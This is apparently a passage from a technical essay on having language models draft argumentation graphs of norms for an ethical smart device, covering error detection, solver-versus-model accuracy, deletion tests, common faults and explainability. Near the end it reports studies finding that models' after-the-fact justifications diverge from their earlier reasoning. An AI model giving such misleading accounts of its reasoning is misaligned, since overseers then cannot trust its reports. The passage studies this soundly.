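The detection rates count a defect as found if at least one of the reviewer's three runs caught it. The reviewer raised false objections more often for graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than for those without (5.6%), partly because it mistook premises that block an argument for premises that support it. Norms often have exceptions, so graphs of norms may draw more of these false objections.

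All four defects make a graph malformed. They don't include a missing conflict or a reversed attack in a graph that otherwise looks fine. Those mistakes would matter most for the speaker, and the reviewer's high detection rate is only weak evidence that it would catch them.

Bąba and Chudziak propose starting with exact checks that require little computation, then running a solver, and only then a model, with people deciding whatever remains. The solver stage, which they have not yet built, would flag any graph whose main claim comes out defeated or undecided. This suits an essay with one conclusion, but for the speaker it would flag every genuine dilemma.

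Their study also supports giving the model fixed lists to choose from. When the type of argument was a free-text field, 24 of the 112 generated graphs contained a type that does not exist in the intended classification, and neither checker could have detected it. Fields with a fixed list of values had no such errors. *GroundWork* (2026) applies the same idea to relations by fixing which types of node each type of link may connect. For the speaker, a program could reject any drafted norm that uses a statement outside the agreed ten or has an obligation as its condition.

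Another option is to have models debate how claims relate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), by the same two researchers, tested this with a proponent, an opponent and a judge. Debating only the relations the system was unsure about gave the best results, while debating every relation did not improve on the best simpler method.

### Whether a graph improves a model's decisions

Han and colleagues tested this on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case or whether a reply changed someone's mind.

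| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier method that builds graphs | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, their own method | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral starting score | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg's graph, judged by a language model instead of a solver | 75.1% |

A decision model returns a score for each possible answer instead of writing text. Qnt-Arg starts from that score, drafts arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, and uses a solver to adjust the score. It beat the decision model by 1.4 points, or about 31 questions. With a neutral starting score, it did worse than the decision model alone, so the graph is better at correcting the model's score than at replacing it. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

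They also tested graphs on fact-checking, with pieces of evidence as the arguments. If two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one defeats the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the hole to vomiting. A language model given only the evidence answered yes. A decision model rated the article's text as more credible than its headline, so the text defeated the headline. The language model answered no when it was also given the ratings and the grounded extension.

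Across three collections, the version that used the graph only when the grounded extension excluded some evidence gained 0.2 to 3.1 points over a model given the same evidence. The gains are small partly because, with ten pieces of evidence, the grounded extension contained all of them in 73% to 94% of cases. The method also draws no arrow between contradictory pieces of evidence that are equally credible, so it can accept both.

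These tasks have known answers, and none of them tests which actions an agent may take. They are more informative about whether a solver or a language model should do the computing. Judging Qnt-Arg's graph with a language model instead of a solver lowered the score by 3.3 points. Sanayei and colleagues found a similar weakness when models had to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with those from a formal scoring rule, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average on the online debates was 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 with the best ones. Reordering the arguments without changing their relations lowered one model's result from 0.45 to 0.34, whereas a solver's result does not depend on the order of the arguments.

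### What one missing arrow does to the speaker

The solver still uses only the arrows it is given. The speaker's graph has six defeats, and the table shows the result of deleting each one in turn. The table omits the facts and A4, which are in every extension.

| Deleted defeat | Preferred extensions | Grounded extension | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {A2}, {A3, A5} | nothing | privacy, or reporting and collecting data |
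| A1 → A2 | {A2}, {A3, A5} | nothing | no change |
| A2 → A1 | {A3, A5} | nothing | The privacy option disappears. |
| A2 → A3 | {A2, A3}, {A3, A5} | A3 | Reporting is always required, in one case together with privacy. |
| A2 → A5 | {A3, A5} | A3, A5 | The privacy option disappears, even under grounded semantics. |
| A5 → A1 | {A2}, {A1, A3, A5} | nothing | One option requires both legal compliance and collecting data without permission. |
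| A5 → A2 | {A2} | nothing | Only the privacy option remains. |

Five of the six deletions change the preferred extensions. Three of those five remove the dilemma, two in favour of collecting data and one in favour of privacy. In those three cases, the agent would receive a single clear recommendation and no sign of an error.

Liao and colleagues did leave the defeat A2 → A5 out of their published summary. Without it, nothing defeats A5, so even a cautious semantics such as grounded semantics accepts collecting data without permission.

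The arrow A1 → A2 seems dispensable until the stakeholders pool their norms. In the pooled graph, A1 needs it to defend itself against A2. Without it, the graph has two extensions instead of three, and the option to comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat is lost.

Good average accuracy is not enough, because a model can still miss one of the five consequential arrows. If it finds each arrow with a probability of 80.6%, and its errors are independent, it will find all five only about a third of the time. This is a rough illustration, because Pirozelli and colleagues measured something different from conflicts between norms.

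### A test procedure

1. **Run cases with known answers.** The three-argument chain should give {A, C}, and three witnesses who call each other unreliable should give no stable extension. The speaker should have two preferred extensions before pooling and three afterwards. These cases test the program, not the norms.
2. **Delete each defeat in turn.** Recompute the extensions and list the arrows whose deletion changes the advice. A person should check these against the source text first. Delete two-way conflicts as a whole too, since someone who overlooks a conflict will probably overlook both directions. If the speaker's graph lacks both arrows between A2 and A5, its only extension requires it to protect privacy and to collect data without permission, which no single deletion produces.
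3. **Add each missing arrow in turn.** The speaker's four duties have six ordered pairs without an arrow. Three additions change the preferred extensions: A1 → A5, A3 → A5 and A5 → A3. Adding A3 → A2, which makes the conflict between reporting and privacy mutual, changes nothing at this stage. An engineer with time to settle only one doubtful contrary should therefore start with the one between legal compliance and data collection.
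4. **Ask the stakeholders.** Show them outcomes, not arrows. The user's own graph accepts privacy and rejects reporting, which may surprise a user who asked for threats to be reported. Liao and colleagues suggest collecting norms through a web page that presents dilemmas. The engineer can keep some of the answers back and check later whether the graph reproduces them. Because all stakeholders share the table of contraries, all of them should approve it.
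5. **Keep a log.** For each argument, record the source passage, who or what drafted it and who approved it. For each verdict, record the accepted arguments, the defeats that decided it, the semantics and any ranking. Vasileiou and colleagues similarly want every argument to point to its source text, so that an auditor can spot claims the model invented.

The engineer should repeat these tests after every correction and at every stage of the Jiminy. The deletion test needs one computation per arrow, which is manageable even for thousands of arrows if each computation is fast. The number of possible additions grows faster, since a hundred duties have 9,900 ordered pairs. In a large graph, the engineer may have to test only additions between duties that concern the same device or decision.

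### Common faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom | Example from the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Missing contrary | One extension contains incompatible duties, or a dilemma disappears. | Without the entry that privacy counts against reporting, one extension requires both. |
| Attack in the wrong direction | One side wins every time, often because its argument has no defeaters. | If A3 defeats A2 instead of the reverse, even grounded semantics requires reporting and collecting data. |
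| Duplicate argument | A reason survives through its copy after something has defeated the original. | A second privacy argument without defeaters puts A1, A3 and A5 out, and privacy wins. |
| Omitted option | No argument mentions the option, so its status never changes. | Warning the household has the same status in every extension and under every ranking. |

A missing contrary is easy to overlook because the consistency tests use the same table of contraries that was used to build the graph. If two duties conflict but the table has no entry for them, an extension that contains both will pass. The tests catch a missing arrow only if the contrary is in the table. To find contraries that nobody entered, someone has to read the list of duties in each extension and check whether a device could fulfil them all.

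An exact copy of an argument with all the same arrows does no harm in Dung's theory, because the original and the copy are accepted or rejected together. Problems arise when a model words the same reason in two ways and attaches the objections to only one of them. In systems that compute scores, even an exact copy matters. In the earlier example, one attacker of strength 0.5 lowered a claim's score from 0.5 to 0.25, and listing that attacker twice would lower it to 0.125.

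### How far the graph explains the decision

Alcaraz suggests that argumentation may make an agent's decisions easier to explain, because it conveys a notion of causality. Supporters of graphs drafted by language models often claim more. Dejl and colleagues write that decisions made with these graphs "may be faithfully explained to, and contested by, humans". *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also takes its explanations from the graph, on the grounds that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that affected its answer.

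The claim holds for the solver's step. If the speaker rejects A1, anyone can verify that A5 is accepted and defeats A1. *ARGORA* (2026) does this kind of tracing systematically. It intervenes on one link at a time, much as the deletion test does, to see which links determined the decision. It describes the resulting explanations as valid within the graph's explicit mechanism, and leaves open whether they help users.

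The decision must also come from the solver itself. In Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, a language model makes the final judgement after seeing the solver's result and all the evidence. The graph may have influenced that judgement, but it doesn't show the whole reason for it.

Drafting the arguments is harder to explain. If a model wrote A5 and omitted an argument for warning the household, the graph does not show why. We could ask the model, but its explanation can be coherent and still misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces such explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how that process works.

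In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior. Such explanations therefore contain real information, although even for the best models they corrected only roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compares the reasoning that models produced before a verdict on 200 moral dilemmas with the justification they gave afterwards. The comparison was possible for eight models. The main type of argument differed in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. The justifications appealed to consequences more often than the reasoning did, and to values less often. A single model classified all the arguments, so some of these differences may be classification errors. For two of the eight models, the researchers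 had only a summary of the reasoning.

The model's reasons for including an argument in the graph may not matter much. A norm belongs there because a stakeholder approves it and the source text supports it, whatever led the model to write it down. Stakeholder approval doesn't address omissions, however, because stakeholders cannot approve or reject an argument they never see. Someone who knows the sources should therefore list the options and the main objections before looking at the model's draft, then check what the draft left out.
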